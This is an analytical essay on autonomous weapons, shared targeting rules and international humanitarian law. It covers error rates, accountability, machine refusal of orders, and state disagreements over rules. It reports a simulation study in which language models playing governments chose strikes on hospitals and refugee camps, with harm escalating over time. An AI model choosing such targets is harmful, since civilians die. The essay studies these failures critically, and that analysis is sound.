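A weapon also has to be right repeatedly. It may see the same hospital from several directions, in rain or smoke, and one mistake can be enough to destroy the hospital. If its software is right 99% of the time on each look and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake over 20 looks is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The weapon could wait until several looks gave the same result, but that would help less if the same smoke affected all of them.

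Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how language models choose targets when they already know what each target is. In each simulation, six copies of the same model played six countries in a 14-turn air war. Each turn, every country could choose up to three actions from 30 options, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the 30 options were strikes on plainly civilian targets: a hospital, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a commercial airport and a residential city. Drinkall ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1.

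All three models attacked civilian targets. Llama 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 an average of 0.90 times. Six countries taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns can take at most 252 actions, so even Llama's attacks on civilian targets were only about 1.4% of the possible total. But no competent military lawyer would approve any of those attacks.

Drinkall also gave every strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, based on three real attacks on each type of target. The figure was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Across all the models, the average rose from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 near the end. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians reportedly needed approval from the defence secretary or the president.

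The rise casts doubt on the argument that machines are safer because they don't get angry. The models chose more harmful targets as the war went on, even though they had no dead friends to avenge. They may have imitated the way people write about escalating wars, or responded to a worsening situation. An earlier kind of test gives models an unlawful order and counts how often they refuse. Drinkall argues that this test isn't enough, because some failures appear only over a sequence of decisions.

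All three models are now well behind the best, and they were playing governments rather than controlling weapons, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how a drone built today would behave. The kind of failure is still informative, though. The menu labelled the hospital as a hospital, so a governor could have blocked every strike on the five civilian targets with five constraints. Written rules would have been very good at stopping bad choices in this simulation, but they would be less use to a weapon that mistook the hospital for a barracks.

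### Twenty fighters among a thousand people

High accuracy can also be misleading when there are few fighters to find. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people in a town, of whom 20 are fighters. Its software correctly flags 95% of fighters (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of civilians (its specificity). It flags 19 of the 20 fighters, but it also flags 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Of the 68 people it flags, only 19 are fighters:

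19 / (19 + 49) ≈ 28%

If the drone attacked everyone it flagged, it would kill more than two civilians for every fighter. The result changes greatly with the specificity and the place:

| Fighters per 1,000 people | Specificity | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of those flagged who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 99% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 19 | 1 | 95% |
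| 500 | 95% | 475 | 25 | 95% |

The last row could be a front line that most civilians have fled. The software is the same as in the first row, but on this front line it is correct for 95% of the people it flags.

This is a problem for the certainty threshold in Arkin's governor. A manufacturer might test its software on equal numbers of fighters and civilians and set it to report 95% certainty for anyone it flags. Even if that figure were accurate in the test, it would be badly wrong in the town. Two states could agree on a threshold of 90%, install identical software and still kill very different proportions of civilians because they were fighting in different places. A common threshold would have to account for how many fighters the weapon is likely to meet, which nobody knows well in a town.

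A human sentry who was right 95% of the time about both groups would also wrongly suspect 49 civilians. But the sentry can shout a warning, ask for papers or send for an interpreter before deciding, and most people leave checkpoints alive. A fair test would give the machine the same chance to gather more information.

Enemies would also make the software less accurate. If fighters learned that it looked for rifles, they could hide their rifles until the last moment. If that cut the sensitivity from 95% to 50%, the drone would flag 10 fighters and the same 49 civilians, so only 17% of those flagged would be fighters. Soldiers face disguises too, but they can notice a new trick and warn each other the same day. A weapon with fixed rules keeps making the same mistake until someone changes its rules or software.

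### The same mistake many times

Machines with the same software can all fail together. Suppose 100 soldiers each encounter an ambulance, and each has an independent 1% chance of mistaking it for a military truck and firing on it. On average, they hit one ambulance, and the chance that they hit more than five is less than one in a thousand. Now suppose 100 drones each encounter an ambulance, and there is a 1% chance that their shared software contains a flaw that makes them all mistake it for a truck and fire. The average is still one, but the drones will hit either none or all 100.

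An average error rate doesn't show this difference, so a weapon could meet Arkin's standard and still be capable of a disaster that no group of soldiers would cause by accident. A mistake in a shared rule set would affect both sides of a war, whereas today it would probably affect only one army. An enemy who discovered the flaw could also trigger it deliberately.

Soldiers' mistakes aren't fully independent either. The crew at Kunduz shared one false belief, and pressure to conform can lead a whole unit to take part in a crime. Machines are also easier to correct after a mistake, because engineers who find a flaw can fix it in every drone that receives the update. After Kunduz, the American military had to retrain more than 9,000 people, and no one could be sure what each of them remembered.

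### Soldiers with better software

Comparing an autonomous weapon with an unaided soldier unfairly favors the weapon, because an army that can build one can also give its soldiers the same sensors and warnings. A fairer comparison is with a person who must approve each attack and is helped by software that can block the attack.

In the town example, suppose a person rechecks the 68 people the software flagged and is also right 95% of the time about both fighters and civilians. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, about 18 fighters and two or three civilians would remain flagged, so 88% of them would be fighters. A second copy of the same software looking at the same pictures would make the same mistakes and clear nobody.

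In practice, a person who has seen the software's answer isn't independent of it. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, and a tired operator with seconds to decide may do little more than press a button. At Kunduz, the crew ignored a correct one. A system that required the person and the software to agree would avoid some of these failures, but it would miss more lawful targets. It would also need a working link to the person, and armies want autonomous weapons partly for places where the enemy has jammed that link.

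No army appears to have published a field comparison of soldiers, autonomous weapons and soldiers using software on similar missions, with outsiders counting the unlawful attacks. Simulations could compare them sooner, if the people and the machines had the same information and time. Counting unlawful attacks in a real war would be much harder. For the single strike at Kunduz, investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and gathered over 3,000 pages of evidence, and the military and MSF still give different death tolls.

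## Who is responsible when a weapon follows the shared rules and civilians die?

Suppose a drone is running the current version of the shared rules. It finds four trucks loaded with rockets beside a warehouse where doctors opened a temporary ward two days ago. The rule for estimating civilian deaths counts people in the open and people in buildings listed as occupied, and the warehouse isn't listed. An hour earlier, the drone filmed ambulances unloading stretchers at the door, but no rule covers such evidence. The drone estimates that no civilians will die, fires, and kills 30 patients, and its log shows that it obeyed every rule.

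Anyone watching the film would have guessed that patients were inside, so the strike was plainly wrong and may well have been unlawful. But nothing malfunctioned, and nobody meant to kill a patient.

### What present law asks of each candidate

According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have affirmed that humans must keep responsibility for using weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine. Several people and institutions could still be held responsible.

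The commander has the clearest duties. In the ICRC's view, before activating a weapon, commanders must assess every strike it could make across the whole area and period in which it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. Zurek and colleagues, who designed software to run the legal tests, agree that a commander who delegates a test is still responsible for the attack. A commander who knew that the software ignored people in unlisted buildings should not have sent the weapon to a town where doctors were opening new wards.

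Failing in that duty isn't necessarily a crime, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, also makes commanders liable for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) doubts that this covers autonomous weapons. A drone can't form a criminal intent, and it may act so fast that its commander has no warning of the harm. Knowing what the drone can do probably isn't enough to make the commander liable.

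The operator chose to launch the drone, and *Warfare* suggests that this makes a person a better candidate for blame than the machine. But Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility include being able to reasonably foresee the consequences, and an operator who entered a patrol area on orders and had never heard of the ward could not have foreseen them.

Victims would probably have to sue the manufacturer under national law. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of the dead sued the companies that built the ship's air-defence system. A US appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of care to the people at whom authorised military force is directed.

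In theory, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Its armed forces are one of its organs, so their acts count as its own, and nobody has to prove that a particular officer meant to kill patients. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts" on similar grounds. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) summarises it as a system in which states would answer for the harm autonomous weapons do, because no individual has the required intent. However, the state also holds the drone's log. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* warns that a government could keep all the evidence of its responsibility and show none of it to its own public.

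No international body maintains targeting rules for many armies, so nobody has written law for one. If such a body were set up as an international organisation, it would probably have immunity in national courts. The civilians' own government might have voted for the rule the weapon followed. The attacking state would still have duties towards the civilians, whatever the body had approved.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

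The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), argued that for some weapons the search for a responsible person must fail. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. It knows exactly what it is doing. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considers three candidates:

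- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commander** is responsible when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. But the aircraft picks its own targets, and the more freely it does so, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it.
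- **The machine** could be responsible only if people could punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow compares an autonomous armed aircraft to a child soldier, who can act independently but can't be held fully responsible. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical because an army must either hold no one responsible for some deaths or punish an officer for something the officer didn't control.

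The argument is much weaker for the drone at the warehouse. The drone didn't choose its own goals, and a simple test would have revealed that its fixed rule always ignored people indoors. Sparrow himself accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. The responsibility gap could reappear in the parts of the drone that learn. If a neural network passed all its tests and then misclassified an ambulance as a rocket truck, perhaps nobody could have foreseen the error.

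Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that the responsibility gap exists even for Sparrow's aircraft. They point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa. They argue that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children committed, because people who give weapons to someone unfit to use them must answer for the results. Robillard goes further in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), concluding that there are "no killer robots, just us".

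Kony is easy to blame because he armed the children to kill unjustly. An officer who sends out a well-tested weapon for a lawful purpose is harder to blame. In Arkin's software, the operator must type a name to accept responsibility before launch. This makes later blame less of a surprise, but it doesn't give the operator any more control over the drone.

### When the standard itself is at fault

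Simpson and Müller's own account starts with a bridge. Engineers must build it to a required standard, officials must set and enforce that standard, and drivers must obey the posted limits. If the bridge collapses, the person to blame depends on what went wrong. The same reasoning works for the drone:

| The bridge | The drone | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| A 7-ton truck crosses despite a 5-ton limit | A commander uses it somewhere the rules exclude | The user |
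| The builder put too much sand in the concrete | The software applies an agreed rule wrongly | The engineer, and probably the inspector |
| It met a legal standard that was too lax | It applies an agreed rule that ignores people indoors | The public authorities behind the standard |
| The rainfall was of a kind expected once in 300 years | It fails in a way that no reasonable standard would prevent | Nobody |

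The warehouse strike belongs in the third row. Simpson and Müller set two conditions for a morally acceptable standard. The weapons must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. The drone had already filmed the stretchers, so a safer rule was possible, and the people who wrote the rule would be to blame even if drones killed fewer civilians overall than soldiers did.

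With a shared rule set, though, "the public authorities" might be a hundred governments that agreed on the wording as a compromise. Each could say that it had wanted a stricter rule. Publishing the proposals and votes would at least show which of these claims were true.

Simpson and Müller think it could be permissible to use robots that attacked, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, if nobody could build better ones and soldiers would do worse. In their view, no one would be to blame for those civilian deaths. Compensation might still be due, as it might be from a company that sells a valuable malaria drug knowing that it will harm a few patients. States could pay into a common fund so that relatives wouldn't have to find a guilty person before being compensated.

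### "The system cleared it"

A shared rule set would make some violations easier to prove. If a commander set a drone's certainty threshold below the agreed minimum, investigators could compare the setting with a public standard. Without that standard, they would have to argue about what a reasonable commander would have chosen. But a commander who left the settings alone could say in their defense that the drone had passed a test approved by governments around the world.

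Courts have dealt with a similar excuse from soldiers who were following orders. Grimal and Pollard trace how the law treats it in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. The 1945 charter of the Nuremberg tribunal allowed orders to reduce a punishment but not to excuse a crime. Article 33 of the Rome Statute is more lenient. It can excuse people who had a legal duty to obey and didn't know the order was unlawful, unless it was manifestly unlawful. American courts-martial ask whether "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known the order was unlawful.

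The commander at the warehouse would fail the first of these conditions, because the software permitted the attack but didn't order it. An operator whose superior ordered the launch would have a better case.

Two trials in Leipzig in 1921, both over hospital ships sunk by German submarines, show how much can depend on what the accused had been told. The court acquitted the commander who sank the Dover Castle on naval orders. The navy had told its officers that the enemy was misusing hospital ships, and the court accepted that he believed the orders were lawful. But it convicted two officers who had helped fire on survivors in the lifeboats of the Llandovery Castle, because anyone would know that this was a crime. A commander who trusted an official list of occupied buildings resembles the man who sank the Dover Castle. One who saw stretchers being carried into a building and launched the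 weapon anyway would be closer to the officers who fired on the lifeboats.

Legal advice can work in the same way. In 2002, lawyers in the US Justice Department defined torture so narrowly that the CIA could use very harsh interrogation methods. Three years later, Congress made good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor in deciding whether interrogators should have known their methods were unlawful. A rule set approved by many governments would look far more trustworthy than one government's secret memo.

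The drone's clearance may therefore be most useful to the commander as evidence of an honest mistake. If the log records a prediction of no civilian deaths, it is hard to prove that the commander expected any. Similarly, the US military concluded that the Kunduz strike was not a war crime because the personnel involved did not know they were attacking a hospital. States could limit this effect by agreeing that passing the shared rules is necessary but not sufficient for a lawful attack. They could also require commanders to record what else they knew. A report about the new ward that the commander received the evening before would then count for more than the log.

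### Should a weapon refuse an order?

A soldier must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, and Grimal and Pollard think a machine should too. Their system first checks that an order is genuine. It then tests the attack for distinction, proportionality and precautions, and repeats those tests as circumstances change. Finally, it compares the order with other treaties and the army's own manuals and rules of engagement (ROE). Neither the manuals nor the ROE can loosen the law, so the machine would refuse to torture a prisoner even if a government memo authorized it.

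It could refuse in three ways:

- **Passive refusal:** it reports the problem, and the commander may give a similar order again.
- **Active refusal:** it rejects the order but will consider similar ones.
- **Preventative refusal:** it rejects the order and blocks similar ones.

States disagree about when soldiers should refuse orders. In 2006 Ehren Watada, an American lieutenant, refused to deploy to Iraq because he believed the war was illegal. A US military court wouldn't hear that defence, and the army later discharged him on unfavourable terms. In 2005 a German court had acquitted, on grounds of freedom of conscience, a major who refused to work on a computer project that might support the same war. German soldiers may also refuse orders that violate human dignity. Grimal and Pollard leave dignity out of their test because they consider it too vague to program.

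Kwik and colleagues propose a much narrower design, in which a weapon can block its own use entirely if it is banned by treaty, can't be aimed at a particular military target or would cause unnecessary suffering.

For their most extreme case, an order to launch a nuclear weapon, Grimal and Pollard recommend passive refusal, which leaves the final decision to a person. Passive refusal also has a legal benefit. If the drone had reported that the warehouse was probably a hospital and the commander had ordered the strike again, the log would prove that the commander had been clearly warned. Arkin's requirement that two people release a blocked attack would create the same kind of record.

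People need a way to overrule a machine that wrongly refuses to attack. Grimal and Pollard compare their system to the anti-stall software that corrects a pilot's mistakes, but they acknowledge that a faulty version of such software led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet. A drone that wrongly refused to attack the rocket trucks might leave a town open to bombardment, and nobody could overrule it if it had lost its link to its operators.

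However, the ability to refuse orders wouldn't have saved the patients in the warehouse, because the drone would have checked the order against the same rules that had led it to classify the building as empty. To catch a mistake in the shared rules, it would need a check that doesn't rely on them, such as a network trained to recognise signs of a hospital.

### Killing by sensor and rule

Even if the rules were perfect and the drone attacked only enemy soldiers, some philosophers would object that it violated the soldiers' dignity. Peter Asaro argues that a person must consider a human life before it is taken. In a passage Devitt quotes, he says that person must have time to deliberate, be suitably trained and informed, and be accountable for the decision. If software could distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do, Asaro would see that as a reason to give soldiers its advice,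 but they would still have to decide.

Sparrow argues that respect for an enemy requires, at the least, that somebody accept responsibility for the death, and that the relatives are entitled to know who it was and why. Otherwise, he says, we treat enemies like vermin. His argument rests on what victims are owed, so it would still hold if a machine could act for the right reasons.

The usual reply is that war already kills people without considering them as individuals. A gunner who shells a trench ten miles away knows nothing about the men in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Grimal and Pollard quote Adam Saxton's observation that war itself damages human dignity by deliberately sacrificing lives for military goals. It's hard to see why a soldier should prefer being killed by a stranger's shell to being killed by an autonomous weapon.

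Mines are a poor example for defenders of autonomous weapons, though. Most states have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, and Sparrow thinks they are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. Artillery is a better example because, although the gunner doesn't know the men in the trench, somebody decided to shell that trench at that time and can be asked why.

Whether the dignity objection succeeds therefore depends on how a commander uses the weapon. A drone sent to destroy the vehicles in one field within the next ten minutes is much like artillery, because a person has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target. A drone that spends a week over a city looking for people who match a profile is more like a flying mine. Both drones could follow the same shared rules, so states that took the objection seriously would also have to limit how long and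 how widely a weapon may search.

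## Would states agree on what the rules say?

Governments already agree on most of the rules' wording. Every state has ratified the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands. Israel never joined Additional Protocol I, but it told a UN committee in 2024 that it "generally recognizes" distinction, precautions and proportionality as customary law, according to the United Nations' *Additional Protocols to Geneva Conventions Protecting Civilians in Armed Conflict Still Relevant*.

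At the same meeting, Ireland's representative complained that some states interpret the rules "so permissively that their protective effect is hollowed out". Two governments can sign the same rule and interpret it differently for decades, but programmers who had to turn that rule into a constraint would need to know which interpretation to use.

### Who has accepted the treaty

Additional Protocol I had more than 170 parties in June 2024, on a list that the United Nations took from Swiss government records. Don Howard writes that every major nation apart from the United States has ratified it. This is wrong, as the list shows:

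| Position in June 2024 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Not a party | United States, India, Israel, Turkey, Iran, Pakistan, Indonesia |
| Party, with a reservation or declaration | Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Japan, South Korea |
| Party, without one | Ukraine, North Korea, Poland, Brazil, Iraq |

The seven countries in the first row have well over two billion people, and four of them (the United States, Israel, Turkey and Iran) are major makers of armed drones. Customary law binds them too, but they disagree about which parts of the Protocol are custom. To use a shared rule set based on the Protocol, they would have to accept software containing rules they have declined to accept by treaty.

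About 40 parties attached a reservation or declaration when they joined the protocol. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, prints many of the texts in its entry for the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. China's only reservation concerns extradition, so on paper it has accepted the targeting rules with fewer qualifications than Britain has. But this doesn't show how Chinese officers interpret "excessive".

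Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Belgium and Australia all measure military advantage over the attack as a whole, and Australia adds that the advantage can include the safety of the attacking forces. Kwik and colleagues divide incidental harm by military advantage, so an Australian officer could use a larger denominator than an officer who left that safety out. The two could get different answers even if their governments had agreed on the limit p.

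Some statements would make the rules depend on who the enemy is or how it behaves. When the United Arab Emirates joined in 1983, long before it established relations with Israel, it declared that it had no obligation to apply the Protocol to Israel. Britain accepts the bans on attacking civilians on the basis that its enemy will observe them too. If the enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain claims a right to take measures that the Protocol otherwise forbids to make the enemy stop, but only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. An accurate British version of the shared rule set would therefore need a way to suspend some of the protections for civilians under those conditions.

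The Protocol has six equally authentic language versions, and Egypt found that the Arabic one differs from the others in substance as well as wording. A machine-readable version would in effect be a seventh, and states would have to decide which version prevails when they conflict.

### The farmer who plants bombs

Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Suppose a farmer who belongs to no armed group plants roadside bombs on Monday and Thursday nights and ploughs on the days between. On the ICRC's reading, the farmer is a lawful target while going out, planting the bomb and coming home, but not while ploughing on Tuesday. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* rejects this "revolving door" of protection and lets forces attack someone with a pattern of hostile acts even between those acts.

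Applying the ICRC's version of the rule requires information about what the farmer is doing now. Applying the American version also requires a record of what he did last week and a definition of how many bombs make a pattern, such as two or five. A drone filming the field on Tuesday would have to hold its fire under the ICRC's version but might be free to attack under the American one.

The two positions are closer on full-time fighters. The ICRC accepts that forces may attack people whose continuing job in an armed group is to fight, even when those people are asleep. But the software would have to determine who has such a job, which is hard to do from the air.

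### Trucks full of oil

States agree that an army may attack trucks carrying fuel to enemy tanks, but they disagree about trucks carrying crude oil that the enemy will sell to pay for the war. The United States says that objects that sustain the enemy's ability to fight can be military objectives, and in 2015 its aircraft destroyed oil trucks that earned money for Islamic State. Many other states and the ICRC want a closer link between the target and military action. A contributor to Just Security's *Law of War Manual* page writes that economic importance alone doesn't make civilian infrastructure a target, and that an attack must offer a definite military advantage.

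The stored rule would have to branch on what the oil is for:

- If it fuels military vehicles, the trucks can be military objectives for every state.
- If its only use to the enemy is the money it brings in, an American drone may treat the trucks as military objectives, but a drone following the narrower reading must leave them alone.

Better sensors wouldn't settle this, because both armies could know exactly where the oil was going and still disagree. The American branch would also need a limit, because taxes on bread and shoes pay for wars too, and a rule that covered every source of revenue would leave very little of a country's economy protected.

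### What to presume in doubt

In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts of the US Military Academy compare how states apply the Protocol's rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. With the declarations in the Dutch database, their comparison gives a drone at least five different instructions:

| Whose reading | What to do in doubt | What the stored rule would need |
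|---|---|---|
| Britain | Presume civilian status only if "substantial doubt" remains, without overriding the duty to protect one's own troops | A definition of "substantial", and an exception when troops are in danger |
| France | Presume civilian status, unless this conflicts with protecting one's own troops or military position | A similar exception |
| Norway | Weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking | A threshold that changes with the target |
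| United States, before July 2023 | Presume nothing, but don't attack on merely speculative grounds | A minimum amount of evidence |
| United States, from July 2023 | Presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective | A definition of "indicates" |

Suppose a drone is 75% sure that a figure beside a road is an enemy fighter. With a fixed threshold of 80%, it may not fire. With the same sensor data, it could be allowed to fire on the British or French reading if a friendly patrol were about to come round the bend, or on the Norwegian reading if the figure seemed to be a senior commander.

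The United States adopted the presumption of civilian status in 2023. It had rejected the presumption in its earlier manual as unrealistic in combat and warned that enemies would exploit it. Nasu and Watts think the new wording goes further than the Protocol, because it makes the presumption a starting point for every attack, while the Protocol applies it only when there is doubt. They don't expect soldiers to find it easy to use. In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns*, a military lawyer similarly complains that lawyers must now tell commanders to presume that a target is a civilian but can't tell them how much certainty overcomes the presumption. An autonomous weapon's programmers would have to specify that level of certainty as a number.

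Even the treaty's choice of verbs might matter. When there is doubt, a person "shall be considered" a civilian, while a house or school "shall be presumed" not to be in military use. According to Nasu and Watts, the negotiators chose "considered" deliberately, to avoid confusion with a formal presumption about prisoners of war. A programmer who hadn't read the negotiating records would probably code both rules the same way.

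### People used as shields

Using civilians to shield a military target is unlawful, but states disagree about how much the shields count when an attacker judges proportionality. The Pentagon has changed its own position. The first edition of its manual, in June 2015, treated harm to shields as no bar to an attack. Defence Online (2016) reported that an update eighteen months later made clear that shields are generally civilians whom the proportionality rule protects. Britain's military manual lets commanders take the enemy's unlawful conduct into account, which could mean giving the shields less weight.

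A programmer could store the disagreement as one number, w:

expected harm = other civilians + w × shields

Suppose an attack on an ammunition depot would kill two people who live next door and ten people the enemy has brought in as shields, and the attacker considers more than eight deaths excessive.

| Weight given to each shield (w) | Harm counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Unlawful |
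| 0.5 | 7 | Lawful |
| 0 | 2 | Lawful |

No state has published a value for w. A weight of 0 would make taking hostages useless as a defence but leave the hostages unprotected, while a weight of 1 would reward the side that took them. Some lawyers would count people who volunteer as shields differently from people forced into it, but a drone's camera can't reliably show who volunteered.

States could put all these differences in one file, with a branch for each country. Treaty reservations already work a little like this, as public exceptions to a common text. Everyone could then at least see which rules each army claimed to follow. But a drone that used its own country's branch would be applying national rules in a common format. Governments would also have to publish answers they have so far preferred to leave vague.

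### The ICRC's 161 rules

The closest thing to a common database of the law of war is the ICRC's list of customary rules, though it is written for people. In 1995, an international conference of governments and Red Cross organisations asked the ICRC to report on which rules had become customary law. Henckaerts (2007), who co-led the work, writes in *Customary International Humanitarian Law* that it took nearly ten years, involved more than 150 experts and drew on research in nearly fifty countries. The study, published in 2005, lists 161 numbered rules, with a second volume of the practice behind them. The ICRC keeps updating an online version, and between 2022 and 2024 it added practice from eight countries, including Nigeria, Brazil and the Philippines.

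Governments asked for the study but never voted on the rules. In November 2006, John Bellinger and William Haynes, the top lawyers of the US State and Defense Departments, sent the ICRC a long criticism, which they published the following year as *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* (Bellinger and Haynes, 2007). They accepted that many of the rules were binding, but they weren't prepared to accept the study's conclusions without further analysis.

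Bellinger and Haynes thought the study relied too heavily on military manuals and UN resolutions and too little on what armies do in combat. They also objected that it treated widespread practice as evidence that states believed the law required it, when a customary rule needs separate proof of the practice and the belief. A manual might include a rule because a treaty requires it, or as a matter of policy. For example, the United States also applies its manual's rules in civil wars, without accepting that the law obliges it to.

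Henckaerts replied that one manual can represent thousands of decisions, because it shows what an army trains its soldiers to do. Combat practice alone would be misleading, since attacks on civilians happen in many wars but remain illegal. He also denied that proving a custom requires a fixed amount of practice. Armies discuss targeting constantly but rarely need to discuss the white flag, so lawyers have much less material on the flag.

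The most awkward objection for a shared rule set is about whose practice counts. Bellinger and Haynes wanted more weight for "specially affected" states, meaning those with a distinctive history of taking part in wars. They complained that the study tended to treat countries with little experience of war as equal to those with a great deal. Applying this principle to the shared rules would give the countries that fight most often the most say over what weapons may do. Without it, the United States might object to the rules as it did to the study.

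The American lawyers Bellinger and Haynes also thought the study oversimplified. Rule 31 reads, in full, "Humanitarian relief personnel must be respected and protected." The lawyers pointed out that under the treaties, aid workers need the consent of the state where they work and must keep to their mission. But they added that nobody may attack aid workers merely because they lack consent. So the ICRC and the United States disagree about the rule but agree on the part a weapon's code needs, which is whether the weapon may fire. The code can leave out consent and mission terms, so it may be easier to agree on than the law it comes from.

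### How allies share orders

Allies who fight together need compatible rules of engagement (ROE), but they manage without a single set.

NATO keeps a catalogue of numbered measures. For each operation, commanders request the ones they need and the alliance's governing council authorises a selection. In 2009, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in San Remo, Italy, published a handbook that offers any country a similar list, with blanks for details such as the area or type of target. The numbering saves time and prevents misunderstandings between officers who speak different languages, but governments still choose the content.

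Each ally can then add national caveats, which are limits on what its own forces may do. In Afghanistan, for instance, Germany kept most of its troops in the north. So a country's drone may carry out only attacks that the law, the alliance's orders and the country's own caveats all allow.

Suppose the alliance forbids strikes within 300 metres of a hospital and one member forbids its own drones to strike within 500. Trucks parked 400 metres away are a permitted target for the other members' drones but not for that member's. A joint commander who doesn't know this might assign the mission to that member's drone, which wouldn't strike. Caveats therefore work only if allies tell each other about them, but Nasu and Watts note that states rarely make their wartime targeting practices fully available even to allies.

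This arrangement suits autonomous weapons quite well, since software is good at applying several limits at once. It also shows that allies need to merge few of their rules. After decades of planning and training together, NATO's members still keep their own exceptions to a shared menu of rules, so rivals are unlikely to agree on a full common code.

### Why orders stay secret

An enemy who had a copy of a drone's rules of engagement could park trucks just inside a protected distance, or move them only when the drone may not attack. If the rules set a certainty threshold, the enemy could test disguises on similar software until its certainty fell just below the threshold. American officials worried about this kind of behaviour, fearing that a presumption of civilian status would encourage fighters to mix with civilians.

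The enemy could also work out some rules without a copy, because a drone applies them so consistently. Suppose the enemy knows only that the protected distance is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 metres. It parks a worthless truck 500 metres from a hospital. If the drone attacks, the limit is shorter than that, and if it flies past, the limit is longer. The enemy halves the remaining range each time. After seven trucks it knows the distance to within

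1,000 / 2⁷ ≈ 8 metres.

In a real war, an enemy would need more trucks to work out the distance set in a drone's rules, because a drone may fly past for other reasons, such as cloud or a shortage of missiles. The distance soldiers use would be harder to work out, because they judge distances differently and sometimes break the rules. An army can defend itself by changing the distance for each mission, but not if a shared rule set fixes it.

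Complete secrecy would harm civilians and surrendering soldiers, though. People can't surrender to a drone unless they know which signals it accepts, and hospital staff need to know how to mark the roof. Rules that protect people only if they act in a certain way have to be public. The figures for certainty and acceptable harm are the easiest for an enemy to exploit, but other governments would also want to see them most.

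ROE also change with politics. In March 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained at a news conference about "stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) links the remark to other decisions, including those to replace the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and to abolish teams that worked to limit civilian harm. A government that finds its own rules too restrictive will be reluctant to adopt shared rules that it can't relax without other states' consent.

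### Agreeing to what costs nothing

States find it easiest to give up things they don't expect to need. In 1868, a group of mostly European powers renounced small exploding bullets, but only in wars among themselves. *How international humanitarian law develops* (2022) notes that this limit deliberately left them free to use the bullets in colonial wars. The same article cites historical work on how negotiators of the 1949 Geneva Conventions weakened some protections and left out nuclear weapons. Britain and France later declared that Additional Protocol I doesn't regulate nuclear weapons.

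States writing a shared rule set would face the same temptation. Suppose three states want to require at least 60%, 75% and 90% certainty, respectively, before a weapon attacks a vehicle. If each can veto the common minimum, it will probably end up at 60%, because the least cautious state has no reason to accept more. The other two can keep their higher thresholds as national orders. The common minimum would then forbid only attacks that all three states already forbade.

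An agreed minimum of 60% could still help by stopping a fourth state from using 40%, or a later government from lowering the figure during a war. But it might also lead cautious states to lower their own figures. An officer in the 90% army whose drones kept missing targets could point out that the world had agreed on 60%.

States do sometimes accept burdensome limits, usually after a disaster. An 1899 ban on poison gas failed in the First World War. Governments adopted a new one in 1925, and soldiers and civilians largely escaped gas attacks in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation probably helped at least as much as the treaty. *How international humanitarian law develops* describes the present climate as poor for new binding rules but argues that they are still possible.

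### A narrow core

The most promising common rules would restrict only what a weapon may do on its own. Britain and France refuse to promise absolute protection for dams and nuclear power stations that help an enemy's war effort, so they would probably reject a rule against ever attacking one. But Britain has also declared that it would attack such a site directly only with authorisation "at a high level of command". A rule that no weapon may attack a dam on its own would therefore barely restrict Britain, which already wants a senior person to decide. Britain also claims a right to respond to attacks on civilians, but only after a decision at the top of government, so a rule that no weapon may make that decision would barely restrict it either.

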